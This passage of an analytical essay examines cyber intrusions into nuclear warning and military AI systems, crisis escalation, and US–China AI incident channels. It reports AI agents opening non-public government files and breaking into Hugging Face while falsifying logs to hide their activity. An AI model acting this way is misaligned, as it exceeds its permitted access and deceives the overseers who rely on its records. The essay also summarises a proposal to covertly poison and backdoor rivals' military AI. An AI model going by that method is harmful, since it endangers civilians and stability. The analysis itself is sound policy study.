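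The argument doesn't imply that every intrusion leads to a crisis. Governments expect rivals to spy on them, and a state that assumes an intruder is spying will often be right. After hackers stole the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government, America's intelligence chief, James Clapper, named China as the leading suspect in 2015 and expressed grudging admiration for the operation. The dilemma is sharper for a targeting or warning system, because an intruder could switch from spying to sabotage within minutes and do far more harm. Buchanan's remedies include better basic defences and building trust between particular rivals.

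### Shared conventional and nuclear systems

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, described a related danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many systems that support nuclear forces also support conventional forces. Infrared satellites, for example, warn of a nuclear attack on the United States but also help defend American bases abroad against conventional missiles. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack those satellites only to help its conventional missiles get through, and Washington might conclude that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

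Both kinds of missile warning rely on the same main ground station, so an intruder who entered it to help a regional missile strike would also be inside the nuclear warning system. Acton has argued that cyber operations add to the problem because the victim may be unable to tell espionage from an attack, or to work out quickly what malicious code will do. The intruder may not know that the system has a nuclear role.

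States with small arsenals may have the greatest reason to panic. Schneider notes that North Korea, in its 2022 nuclear law, threatens to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively if it judges that a fatal attack on its important strategic targets is imminent. But an attacker who understands these dangers may avoid shared systems. A government could encourage this by telling rivals privately which kinds of interference it would consider a nuclear matter, but rivals would learn where to attack if the list were too precise.

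### The record of restraint

States have usually answered cyber operations with restraint. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they rarely led to serious escalation. In a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. In the 2023 wargame, too, teams that knew of a vulnerability in their own nuclear command network did not use nuclear weapons unless they also had an exploit.

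Schneider summarises several explanations. Cyber operations give governments more options between doing nothing and using force, and people react to them less emotionally. Military and civilian networks also depend on each other, so attackers may fear damaging systems they use themselves. The events of June 2019 fit the first explanation. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US officials told reporters that the military had attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

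She also complains that too much of the writing on cyber operations and nuclear war rests on unfounded hypotheses about how leaders would behave. This is a fair criticism of the more alarming scenarios, but the record of past operations leaves out those that nobody discovered or disclosed. Most of the known ones stole information or caused limited disruption, so governments may have stayed calm because little was at stake. None is publicly confirmed to have tampered with a nuclear warning system or an AI targeting aid. The evidence supports a calm response to an ordinary intrusion, but it offers much less reassurance about one that seems to be disabling a state's warning systems in a crisis.

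### Proposals to poison a rival's military AI

Some people want their own government to carry out the kind of attack its defenders fear. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese, Russian and other rival military AI, so that the models might fail to recognise American equipment. He thinks the work could begin in peacetime, and that recruiting an engineer inside the rival's programme would offer the best chance of success but carry the highest risk. Adding the poisoned data slowly, or using a backdoor, would make the attack harder to detect.

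Conti expects a benefit even if the rival keeps using the system, because the rival's officers may hesitate or go back to slower human methods. He accepts that rivals could do the same to the United States, which relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He also warns that if a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner might blame Washington. To limit the danger, he wants triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

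His legal case rests mainly on American law, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress for covert action. That doesn't settle whether poisoning would violate the target state's rights. He also uses the principles of the law of armed conflict as a policy guide, without claiming that they bind a state in peacetime. The practical safeguard is also doubtful, because a state that corrupts a rival's model has little control over later retraining or over where the rival uses it, and the same component might end up in a warning system.

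A state that publicly defended poisoning rivals' models in peacetime could still object if somebody poisoned its own, since one country's violation does not make another's lawful. But it would find it hard to argue that the practice is unlawful in principle, and other governments would have less reason to support its complaint. It would also have to accept that a backdoor in its classifier may be a precaution, like those it plants in rivals' models, and not a sign that war is near. It will have to stay out of rivals' nuclear warning and other sensitive systems if it wants them to stay out of the same systems at home.

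### An intruder that no government directed

In 2026 governments had to consider that a suspected intruder might be an AI agent acting without any government's orders. In June an AI agent from OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. No government is known to have ordered this, though the portal was a civilian system rather than a military AI system.

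If Australian staff had noticed the access in June and traced it to an American company's software, the company's nationality would not have made the United States responsible under the commission's articles. Australia would have needed evidence that American officials instructed, directed or controlled the operation. Australia could have asked Washington to help stop the operation. The *Tallinn Manual* says that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for operations that seriously harm another state's rights. Some governments doubt that this duty is binding in cyberspace, and a government can't breach it by failing to stop an agent it doesn't know about.

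AI agents can also leave evidence that looks like the work of a hostile intelligence service. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Investigators usually treat concealment as a sign of bad intent, but it is weaker evidence of a government's involvement if software may also hide its activity while pursuing a badly specified task.

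*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that a powerful AI outside human control would be a new class of threat that defence doctrine doesn't cover. Deterrence might not work on it. The paper also lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways that deterrence could fail, because an aggressor who doesn't expect to get caught has little to fear. These scenarios go well beyond the Australian case, in which investigators could connect the agent to a company.

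A government could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. The victim should therefore judge that explanation by the cooperation and evidence that accompany it. A government that is telling the truth can stop the activity quickly, have the company involved preserve its logs, and hand over the agent's instructions and a list of the systems it entered. The victim can check much of this against its own records. This evidence is not conclusive, since a careful state could prepare false logs, but a refusal to provide any would be a reason for suspicion.

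### Disclosure or silence

A state that discovers an intrusion has to decide whom to tell and whom to blame. It can publish the technical details without naming a culprit, and for that it needs only evidence that the intrusion happened. Because of the delay in the Medicare case, the Australian government spent about three months unable to check what else the agent had reached or warn anyone whose files it had opened.

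Keeping an intrusion quiet can prevent escalation. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft during the Korean War. American leaders knew but didn't publicise it, partly because they feared public pressure for a wider war. By the same logic, a government that privately confronts an intruder leaves both sides free to back down. But allies who use the same software remain exposed, and the public can't judge how the government has handled the risk.

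When a targeting aid is compromised, a sensible order would be to tell the people who rely on it first, then allies that use the same component, then the suspected state if a message might stop the harm. A public statement can usually wait until the repair is complete. It should come sooner if civilians are in danger, or if the intrusion is already public and a rival is giving a false account of it.

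### Hotlines and the US–China channel

A hotline lets governments exchange explanations before either acts on a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first in 1963, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use an existing nuclear-risk link for cyber incidents as well. According to press reports, the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election, but it's hard to tell whether the warning had any effect. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

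In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and began a regular AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, which relays a Chinese ministry statement, the dialogue falls under the trade talks led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides separately promised faster work on military crisis communications.

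The US and Chinese governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, expects that an agent's unauthorised access to the other country's websites could be one trigger. He adds that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report such events. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should be told quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state media, calls for agreement on what counts as a major risk, how soon each side must report, what it must share, and what happens if it fails to.

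Little of this seems to have been settled by the time Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

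After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that promise. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported beforehand that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. None of these accounts describes that session's outcome or shows that the channel is working yet.

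A near miss earlier in the year suggests how such a channel might help the armed forces. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a second-hand commentary, retells a CNN story based on four sources. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly claimed it was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment. This was apparently a fault, not an intrusion, but if troops had boarded the ship, China would have needed a quick and credible explanation.

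The channel is likely to be most useful to a government whose own agent or model has caused trouble abroad, because that government knows something the other side needs and gains by speaking first. Bessent's description fits this use, since he wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. A victim has less reason to use it. An air force that asked a rival about tampering with its air-defence classifier would reveal that it no longer trusted the classifier, perhaps to the country responsible. It could still ask about a server or an agent without naming the affected system.

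Neither government can take what it hears on trust, because an attacker could use the line to reassure its victim. Messages should contain facts that the recipient can check, such as the addresses an agent used and the time at which its operator shut it down. The recipient should not lift restrictions on a suspect system because of a reassurance it has not yet checked. The staff at each end also need practice with each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline built that habit by exchanging test messages every hour.
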